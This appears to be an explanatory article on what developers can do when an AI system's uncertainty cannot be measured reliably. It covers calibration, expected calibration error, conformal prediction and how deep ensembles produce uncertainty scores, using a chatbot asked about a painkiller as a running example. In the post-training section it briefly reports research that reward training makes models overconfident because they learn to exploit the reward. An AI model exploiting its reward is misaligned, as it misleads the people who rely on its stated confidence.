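# Model ensembles and explicit warnings as fallbacks when AI uncertainty cannot be measured reliably

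## What is recommended when an AI system's uncertainty cannot be measured reliably?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that developers who cannot establish a reliable uncertainty measure use "explicit warning systems and/or model ensembles" instead. An uncertainty measure is a number that accompanies an AI system's output and expresses how likely the output is to be wrong, such as a confidence of 90% beside an answer. Developers often cannot show that this number is trustworthy. An ensemble is a set of models that receive the same input and whose outputs are combined or compared.

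Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with the tablets her doctor has prescribed. The chatbot's reply may sound fluent and confident even if it is wrong. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's account of its language model GPT-4, the model's errors were often more convincing than those of its predecessors, for instance because it used an authoritative tone or surrounded the errors with accurate detail. A reliable estimate of uncertainty next to the reply would help her decide whether to call a pharmacist. The Berkeley recommendation covers what she should be given when no such estimate exists.

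The report is about thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer of advanced AI models should hold back. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set such thresholds for themselves. The recommendation appears in a case study on misinformation, which Raman and colleagues define as false information spread without intent to deceive. Language models produce it when they hallucinate (generate erroneous or nonsensical statements), adjust their answers to fit the user's opinion, or fail to correct false facts in a question. Raman and colleagues doubt that a separate limit for each of these is practical or necessary, and suggest a single uncertainty score for each output that covers them all. That score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Model ensembles and explicit warning systems are the fallback when nobody can ensure that match. The case study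 gives this fallback one sentence and does not explain what an explicit warning system is, how many models an ensemble needs, or what should happen when the models disagree.

### Calibration and distribution shift

The match between stated confidence and how often the output is right is called calibration. In a perfectly calibrated system, a share p of all the answers that carry confidence p is correct:

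P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The table below applies the definition to 200 answers from an imaginary chatbot.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if calibrated | Right, in fact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 78 | 12 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 57 | 3 points |

This chatbot is badly overconfident when it states 90% confidence. A user who trusts that number expects 10 errors in 100 answers and gets 22. Raman and colleagues suggest the expected calibration error as one metric. It averages the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number of answers, which here gives (100/200) × 12 + (100/200) × 3 = 7.5 percentage points. That average looks tolerable, but it hides the larger gap among the answers a user would be most ready to believe.

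Calibration differs from accuracy. A system that is right only 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 60% confidence, and that number is still useful. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though the system would classify neither scan as likely diseased. If the 30% estimate is wrong, the doctor is making that distinction based on bad information.

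Rudner and Toner consider good calibration achievable in the laboratory, though not easy. The harder problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developer trained and tested it on. Their example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. For the chatbot, the equivalent might be a question about a medicine that reached the market after the chatbot's training ended. Engineers who expect snow can prepare for it fairly easily, but they cannot foresee most shifts. There is also no mathematical guarantee that a model will be well calibrated on inputs that differ meaningfully from its training data.

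Raman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it also affects conformal prediction, a method whose guaranteed error bounds hold only while the data distribution stays the same. They first recommend that developers describe the distribution of their training data, so that companies building on the model can refine the uncertainty scores for their own setting.

### What the two fallbacks are

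Each model in an ensemble is called a member, and disagreement is how much the members' outputs differ for the same input. Averaging the members' predictions often produces a more accurate answer than one model would give, and disagreement among them is a sign that the answer may be wrong. If four of five models reply to the question about the painkiller that the combination is safe and one warns against it, the developer has a reason for doubt that a single model would not have provided. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that researchers originally introduced ensembles to improve accuracy, and that much of the work on them still ignores uncertainty.

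"Explicit warning systems" could refer to standing disclaimers or to output-specific warnings. A standing disclaimer is a fixed notice, such as a line stating that the chatbot can make mistakes, that appears with every output. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes disclaimers as a common tactic against the harms of overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. They are meant to prompt the user to check the answer elsewhere. An output-specific warning appears only with outputs that some signal has marked as doubtful.

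A standing disclaimer requires no uncertainty measure, so a developer can add the disclaimer today. But the same text would appear beside all 200 answers in the table, 135 right and 65 wrong, so it cannot help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An output-specific warning might, but it needs a signal that picks out the doubtful answers, and any such signal is itself an uncertainty measure, however crude. Rudner and Toner imagine a chatbot that displays a confidence score and a vehicle that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. Both already rely on an estimate of uncertainty, and Rudner and Toner do not propose either as a substitute for one.

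The "and/or" in the recommendation makes most sense if the two measures can be combined. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble could signal uncertainty, and a warning could pass that signal on to the user. The warning would then be only as reliable as disagreement is as an indicator of uncertainty.

### What the cited works support

Raman and colleagues base the recommendation on two sources, the brief by Rudner and Toner and the survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues. Both treat ensembles as one of four main ways to measure uncertainty, alongside approaches such as Bayesian methods, which represent a network's parameters as probabilities. Neither presents ensembles as a fallback for when measurement fails. The recommendation is therefore a little odd, since a developer who lacks a reliable uncertainty measure would be turning to another uncertainty measure.

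Read charitably, the advice to fall back on ensembles means that a developer whose single model produces useless confidence figures may well get better ones from an ensemble. Two sources support that limited claim. Rudner and Toner write that ensembles often provide good estimates in practice and are popular for that reason, though training several models is expensive. Gawlikowski and colleagues judge ensembles well suited to estimating uncertainty, and cite a comparison of methods under distribution shift in which ensembles of only five members seemed to perform best.

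Rudner and Toner explain that ensembling relies on members agreeing about inputs that resemble the training data and disagreeing about inputs that do not. Each member starts training from different initial values, so the members should extrapolate differently when they are far from familiar data. But depending on the type of model, the training data and the input, every member can sometimes produce the same wrong answer, and their agreement then gives a false impression of confidence. Nobody can verify that the mechanism is working for a given ensemble and input. Rudner and Toner accept that fairly good estimates may be enough for some uses, but they conclude that "ensembling should not be considered a reliable method" where the user has to trust the system to identify its own likely failures. The woman with the painkiller is close to that second case, because she probably lacks the knowledge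 to catch the error herself.

The survey makes the same objection in more technical terms. If all members assign a high probability to the same wrong class, their predictions vary little and the ensemble looks certain. Gawlikowski and colleagues add that overconfidence in single members can carry over to the whole ensemble, and they call for research on training methods that lead members to make different mistakes. Their chapter on calibration raises a bigger problem for the recommendation. They write that to make use of uncertainty methods, which include ensembles, "one has to be sure that the network is well calibrated". The survey reports that ensembles frequently improve calibration, which is a good reason to try one, but the developer would still have to check the result, and the fallback is meant for cases where the developer can't.

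The survey does not discuss warnings to users. The closest it comes is noting that people can ignore uncertain predictions or pass them to human experts. This is abstention, which means withholding an output or handing the case to a person instead of answering. Rudner and Toner go somewhat further by stressing that interface design and user training strongly affect how useful an uncertainty estimate is, but their advice is about presenting an estimate that already exists. The idea that a warning can stand in for a missing estimate seems to come from Raman and colleagues.

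Both sources also draw mainly on research into systems with a fixed set of possible outputs, such as image classifiers, while the misinformation case study is largely about language models. Applying that research to language models is not straightforward. Rudner and Toner note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct replies to the same question. If three models gave these replies, a program that compared only their wording would count them as disagreeing.

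### The report's own doubts about warnings

Raman and colleagues recommend warnings but are wary of them. Earlier in the same case study, they list ways developers try to limit misinformation, and they describe encouraging limitation warnings as "simply devolving responsibility to downstream deployers". In a note to that passage, they add that refusals and limitation warnings have been shown to create an impression of humility that may foster overreliance. A user who sees the system admit its limits may conclude that it is careful and check its output less.

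This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the Berkeley note implies. The evidence comes from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, and where the note says "has been shown", the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says only "some of our early studies suggest". The passage is also about GPT-4's tendency to hedge within its own replies, which is slightly different from a notice that a developer prints under every reply. Such a notice may affect people in the same way, or they may stop noticing it.

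In another note in the Berkeley report, Raman and colleagues say that information about confidence or areas of uncertainty is not sufficient risk management on its own when members of the public use a system directly. They argue that developers still use tone, hedging and cautionary disclaimers in ways that make overreliance worse, and that only a sincere effort to avoid manipulative product design will change how users see these systems. This objection would apply even if the displayed confidence were well calibrated.

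They also suggest that a warning may serve the company more than the user. Their example is Google's AI-generated search overview, which could give people incorrect health advice. Based on legal precedent, they think a court is unlikely to hold such models liable, because product warnings, which they describe as hidden, provide grounds for denying responsibility. They consider the risk intolerable whatever the courts decide. They want a human involved in high-risk decisions such as diagnosis, however certain the model is, and they advise against some sensitive deployments altogether when uncertainty and risk are both high.

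The more recent *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for systems that convey calibrated uncertainty and introduce friction at critical decision points. Any developer can add friction, meaning a step that slows users down before they act. But the call for calibrated uncertainty doesn't help in the situation the Berkeley recommendation addresses, where calibrated uncertainty is unavailable.

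How well each fallback works without calibration remains an open question. An ensemble always produces a measure of disagreement, but that measure may not track the error rate. A warning on a specific output can be wrong whenever the signal that triggers it is wrong, and a standing disclaimer avoids this problem only because it is the same for every answer. A developer's options also depend on why calibration is not possible, for example whether there are too few test cases or the inputs have shifted in an unforeseen way.

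## Why can calibration sometimes not be established?

To check calibration, a developer needs a confidence level for each of many outputs and a judgement of whether each output was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already supply both. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration figures. So some developers may lack a calibration figure only because they have not computed one.

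A benchmark only shows how a model does on benchmark questions. To establish calibration for a chatbot that people ask about their medicines, the developer needs enough of its answers to real users' questions at every level of confidence, and must know the right answer to each question.

### Expected calibration error and the number of cases

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which came to 7.5 points for the imaginary chatbot with 200 answers. The developer sorts N checked outputs into M bands by their confidence, for instance 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates

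ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|, summed over the bands m = 1, …, M,

where n_m is the number of outputs in band m, acc(m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence.

A low ECE does not make a confidence figure useful. If the imaginary chatbot had put 67.5% beside all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 135 of the 200 were right, but users could not tell which answers to check. The ECE also changes with the number and width of the bands, and researchers rarely justify their choice of bands, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

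A developer who finds a gap can try to correct it, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods. The simplest replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, so the imaginary chatbot would show 78% where it used to show 90%. But the correction requires the same checked answers as measuring the gap.

Establishing calibration can take many checked answers. Suppose the developer checks 300 answers given with 99% confidence and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.01, so at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, the developer can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1%. If one answer is wrong, the same conclusion requires about 470 answers. These figures are for one confidence band and one group of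 users. With five bands and four groups, the developer needs 20 × 300 = 6,000 checked answers, and for medical questions someone qualified has to check them.

Real tests are often much smaller. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. An audit left 87 usable problems. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved nine problems, or 10.3%. When the problems were grouped by stated probability, the bands held 42, 19, 17, 8 and 1 problems, from lowest to highest. The one problem in the highest band is too few to judge whether a stated 90% is accurate.

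The sample was still large enough to show severe overconfidence, since the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below 61.7%. Showing that a model is well calibrated takes a larger test than showing that it is badly calibrated.

### Missing answers and shifted inputs

Often nobody knows the right answer when the system is in use. The conjectures had no known answers, so Khaitan and colleagues relied on proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. To check the reply about the painkiller, the developer would need to have a pharmacist review it or find out what happened to the woman afterwards.

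Answer keys contain errors too. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about invented financial documents and later ruled two of the questions defective. If a key is wrong in 5% of cases, a model that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time scores about 94%, so it wrongly appears overconfident.

Distribution shift is harder to deal with, because the developer may have plenty of checked answers, but from conditions unlike those the model will face. Sánchez tested the models on the same questions in two settings, one with a folder of only the documents containing the answer and one with many irrelevant documents added. With the irrelevant documents, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.2% to 67.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 89.4% to 77.9%. A model calibrated in the first setting would stay calibrated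 in the second only if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy. The study is small, and Sánchez reports that several of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

A model's calibration can change with the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, they stated 34.2% on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. A developer who measures calibration on a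 mix of easy and hard questions can therefore misjudge it for users who ask mostly hard ones, even if the topics are the same.

In medicine, the inputs also keep changing. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) mentions evolving symptoms and new diagnostic findings, and calls for continuous monitoring. Monitoring helps only if someone keeps supplying correct answers to compare with the model's.

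### Free text, hidden probabilities and post-training

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply:

p(reply | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The probability a language model assigns to a reply is the probability of one exact wording. If three wordings of the same correct answer each have a probability of 30%, the answer has a total probability of 90%, but each wording alone looks doubtful. Correctness is also hard to define, because a reply about a painkiller could be right about a drug interaction and wrong about the dose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see promise in grouping replies by meaning, but they consider measuring calibration for free text an open problem.

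Calibration is also harder to check, though not impossible, when a company hides its model's token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these are often unavailable for commercial models that customers reach through an API, a connection to the provider's servers. The provider can still read them, so this mainly affects companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites evidence that this number can be more reliable than the hidden probabilities, at least in models trained on human feedback. The number also depends on how the prompt is worded, so the company has to test the prompt it will really use.

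After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this post-training, which damages their calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues' explanation that training on example texts tends to produce calibrated confidence, whereas training for a reward leads to overconfidence because the model learns to exploit the reward. Test scoring adds to the problem because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. A developer therefore has to check calibration in the version that users will get, and check it again after each round of training.

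### Calibration of language models in 2025 and 2026

Published calibration results for recent models range from fairly good to very poor. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not have known. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) uses 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Its August 2025 leaderboard showed calibration errors from 34 to 89 points. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives second-hand figures for some newer models.

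| Source | Model | Answers right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 9 points |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34 points |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 points |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 points |
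| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 10% | 51 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 7 points on one set of questions and 46 on another, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Part of the difference comes from the method, since *Humanity's Last Exam* squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. The exam also accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, so low accuracy is expected. The difference is still too large to ignore. A calibration figure describes a model on a particular kind of question, so a developer can't apply a published figure to a medical chatbot.

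Calibration shows signs of improving. In a test on logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and more than 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point. But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, was by far the worst. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a program that guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time.

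A model's stated confidence can be useful for ranking even when the numbers are wrong. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician would do well to start with the ones it rated highest. However, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a case study in which six models judged the age of writers, found that for five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

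### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the need for a calibrated model. Instead of one answer with a confidence figure, the system returns a set of answers, and a mathematical guarantee covers how often the set contains the right one. A common version works like this:

1. The developer sets aside n questions with known right answers that played no part in training, say 99.
2. She gives each question a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
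3. She chooses α, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right answer, say 10%. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new question, the system returns every answer with a score of 0.8 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

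Say the model gives 60% to "safe together", 30% to "take them hours apart" and 10% to "do not combine". The set then contains "safe together" and "take them hours apart", and the woman can see that the system has not settled on one answer. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking of all the scores. Because 90 of those positions are at or below the threshold, the score has a 90% chance of falling there. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger, less helpful sets.

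Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, and its guarantee that the set contains the right one is an average over all cases. The sets could contain the right answer 97% of the time for common medicines and 60% of the time for rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. The method also needs cases with known right answers and a list of possible answers to choose from, and free text doesn't provide such a list.

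The guarantee no longer holds when exchangeability fails. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models saw other models' answers before giving their own. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right one fell from 90% to 74%. For questions on which the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average, which an operator would be watching, was still 76%.

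Rudner and Toner argue that this assumption would fail in all the situations where models tend to go wrong and people most want a measure of uncertainty. They add that developers often cannot tell when it fails. This is a serious objection, although newer versions of the method can handle some kinds of shift.

One approach gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose people over 70 ask 10% of the old questions and 40% of the new ones. Each old question from this group then gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, and every other old question gets 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes how such weights restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. The developer has to know or estimate the weights, but she does not need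 the right answers to the new questions to do so. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights by comparing the meaning of old and new questions, and reports better coverage than the standard method on a multiple-choice benchmark. Weights cannot help with a medicine that appears in none of the old questions, because there are no relevant cases to weight.

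Other versions have different requirements. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) mentions methods for label shift, where the mix of right answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Adaptive methods, which adjust the threshold as cases come in, typically need the right answer soon after each prediction. A weather service gets this feedback the next day, but a medical chatbot may never get it. One guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that a second model, which sorts inputs into groups, is itself well calibrated for many groups, so the developer has to establish calibration for that model instead.

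### Unreliable or only imprecise

A developer can check whether a measure is unreliable or only imprecise by imagining that she collected ten times as many cases of the kind she already has. The measure is only imprecise if the estimate would settle near the true value. It is unreliable if the estimate would settle on a wrong value or if the extra cases could not be scored.

Calibration measured on too few cases is imprecise. The imaginary chatbot was right in 78 of the 100 answers it gave with 90% confidence, so the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 69% to 85%. With 1,000 such answers and the same accuracy, the interval would shrink to about 75% to 80%. Until she has that many, the developer can display the lower bound of 69% as a cautious figure. She can also manage occasional errors in the answer key if she knows roughly how common they are. But if a confidence band contains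 only one case, the interval is so wide that she should treat the band as untested.

A developer cannot reliably measure a model's calibration if right answers are missing, if the test questions differ from real ones in ways the developer cannot describe, or if the tests used an earlier version of the model or a different prompt. Adding a safety margin helps little, because the developer cannot know how large it should be. When the mix of questions has changed, weighting the old test cases can correct for the change, though the estimate becomes less precise. This works only if the developer can show how the mix has changed and has some old test cases of every kind of question users now ask.

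Suppose pharmacists have graded the current version of the chatbot on a few hundred recent questions about drug interactions. Its confidence figures on such questions are then imprecise but usable. If the developer has only exam questions answered by last year's version, the figures are unreliable, even with 50,000 questions.

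## How does an ensemble produce an uncertainty score?

A developer calculates an ensemble's uncertainty score from its members' outputs alone. She doesn't need to know the correct answers, so she can calculate a score for every question a user asks, even if no pharmacist ever grades the answer.

The standard method is the deep ensemble, a set of neural networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

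### The deep ensemble algorithm

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a loss that a network can minimise only by giving true probabilities. The Brier score has this property, and so does the more common logarithmic loss, −log p(right answer).
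2. She creates M networks of the same design and gives each its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default.
3. She trains each network on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time. The networks exchange no information, so she can train them on separate machines at the same time.
4. For a new input x, she runs all M networks and averages the probabilities they give to each possible answer y:

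p̄(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)].

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried adding training examples altered slightly in the direction that raised the loss most. This helped on some datasets, but they do not consider it strictly necessary.

Many older ensembles, especially those built from decision trees, give each member a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. If the sample is as large as the original set of N examples, the chance of leaving out any one example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so each member learns from about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffling the data already provided enough variety.

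Five members can be enough, because the gains from adding more shrink quickly. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

### Why networks trained on the same data differ

A large network can fit the same training examples with many settings of its weights. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. Training moves downhill from a random position, and runs that begin in different places usually end in different valleys. The valleys can be equally deep, so the networks can be about equally accurate even though they compute different functions.

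In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with different starting weights ended up with almost unrelated weights and disagreed on far more images than copies saved at different moments of one training run did. The starting weights mattered more than the order of the training examples.

Members should differ most on inputs far from the training data, because the loss constrains them only at the training examples. Suppose two members are trained on examples at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the right answers are also 0, 1 and 2. One learns y = x and the other learns y = x + 0.1 × x(x − 1)(x − 2). Both fit all three examples perfectly. Their answers differ by only about 0.04 at x = 1.5, which lies between the examples, but by 6 at x = 5, which lies well outside them.

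However, nothing guarantees that members will disagree. If both had learned y = x, they would both predict 5 at x = 5, even if the true value were different. This is plausible because networks of the same design tend to learn similar functions.

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a large network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones inside it. Averages vary less than their components, so two large networks differ less than two small ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured the effect in several families of language models. Disagreement was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ lay between 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger would therefore reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%.

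Ensembles of large models can still be useful. Disagreement falls as models grow, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the error left after averaging falls even faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of what the models have not learned. That estimate depends on how much of the loss no model could remove, which is hard to know. In any case, a developer who moves to a larger model needs a new threshold for "too much disagreement".

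### The score for numerical predictions

Uncertainty about a prediction can come from the case or from the model. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case, for example when the woman asking about her painkiller doesn't mention the dose. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as the effects of a rare medicine. More training examples can reduce model uncertainty, but they cannot remove the uncertainty caused by a missing dose.

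When the output is a number, each network in a deep ensemble gives a mean μ_m, its best guess, and a variance σ²_m, which expresses how widely it expects the true value to scatter around that guess. The law of total variance combines them:

total variance = (average of the σ²_m) + (variance of the μ_m).

The average of the members' own variances estimates data uncertainty. The variance of their means is the disagreement, and it estimates model uncertainty.

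Suppose three networks predict how many hours a dose of the painkiller will last. Their means are 3, 6 and 9 hours and their variances are 2, 3 and 4.

- The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, 6 hours.
- The average variance is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3.
- The variance of the means is [(3 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² + (9 − 6)²]/3 = 6.
- The total variance is 3 + 6 = 9, a standard deviation of 3 hours.

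Two thirds of the total variance comes from disagreement, so the developer would probably gain more from better training data on this medicine than from asking the woman for more details.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, show why the split is useful. They trained a Bayesian network on 750 points from a noisy curve, with many points in three regions and few in between. The model uncertainty showed where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not, because it was also high where the curve was noisy. The same formulas apply to an ensemble, with a handful of trained networks in place of random draws from a distribution over weights.

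Ensemble size affects the score. With M independent members, the variance of their means is on average (M − 1)/M of the variance for a very large ensemble, which is half for two members and 80% for five. A developer comparing ensembles of different sizes should first multiply each variance by M/(M − 1), as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do.

### The score for a choice between answers

For a choice between fixed answers, the usual measure is entropy, which expresses how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

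H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y.

With two answers, entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50% and 0 when one of them is certain. The entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) × Σ H(p_m) + disagreement.

- H(p̄) is the total uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction.
- (1/M) × Σ H(p_m) is the average uncertainty of the individual members. It is the estimate of data uncertainty.
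- The disagreement is the difference between the two. It is the estimate of model uncertainty, and researchers also call it mutual information.

The disagreement is zero if all members give the same probabilities, whatever these are, and positive otherwise. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

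Suppose three networks each give a probability that the painkiller is safe with the woman's tablets. The entropies are in bits.

| Members' probabilities of "safe" | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.286 | 0.648 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

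When all three members give 0.50, the total uncertainty is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. A developer who looked only at disagreement would treat this like a confident answer, so she should check the total too.

With probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, each member makes a fairly confident prediction, but the third contradicts the other two. Their disagreement accounts for 0.65 bits, which is most of the total uncertainty. An ensemble is most useful in this case, because a developer with only one of these networks would have seen a confident answer and had no reason to doubt it.

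Now suppose the combination is dangerous but all three members give a 99% probability that it is safe. The disagreement is zero and the total is only 0.08 bits. Both numbers would be the same if the combination were safe, so no formula based only on the members' outputs can detect this shared error.

### Problems with reading the score as model uncertainty

The formulas don't reliably separate "data uncertainty" from "model uncertainty", despite those labels. If all three members give 0.50, the formula attributes the whole bit of uncertainty to the data. That is right if the question is ambiguous. But the members might also give 0.50 because none of them has learned anything about the medicine, which would be model uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make this objection in general form in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The members' average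 entropy is an estimate of the true data uncertainty, but it may be a poor one if the members have learned too little, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to how the disagreement score ranks cases. Suppose the probabilities from a very large ensemble are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They regard this as close to complete ignorance, so they think a measure of model uncertainty should be at its maximum, but the disagreement score is only 0.28 bits. If half the members give 0 and the other half give 1, the score is a full bit, even though the members have narrowed the possibilities down to two. The score is therefore highest when members confidently contradict each other, which is not quite the same as ignorance. This matters less than they suggest for deciding whether to doubt an answer, since total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases.

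Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on what information the model receives. For example, an unstated dose is data uncertainty for a chatbot that must answer at once, but that uncertainty can be removed if the chatbot can ask for the dose.

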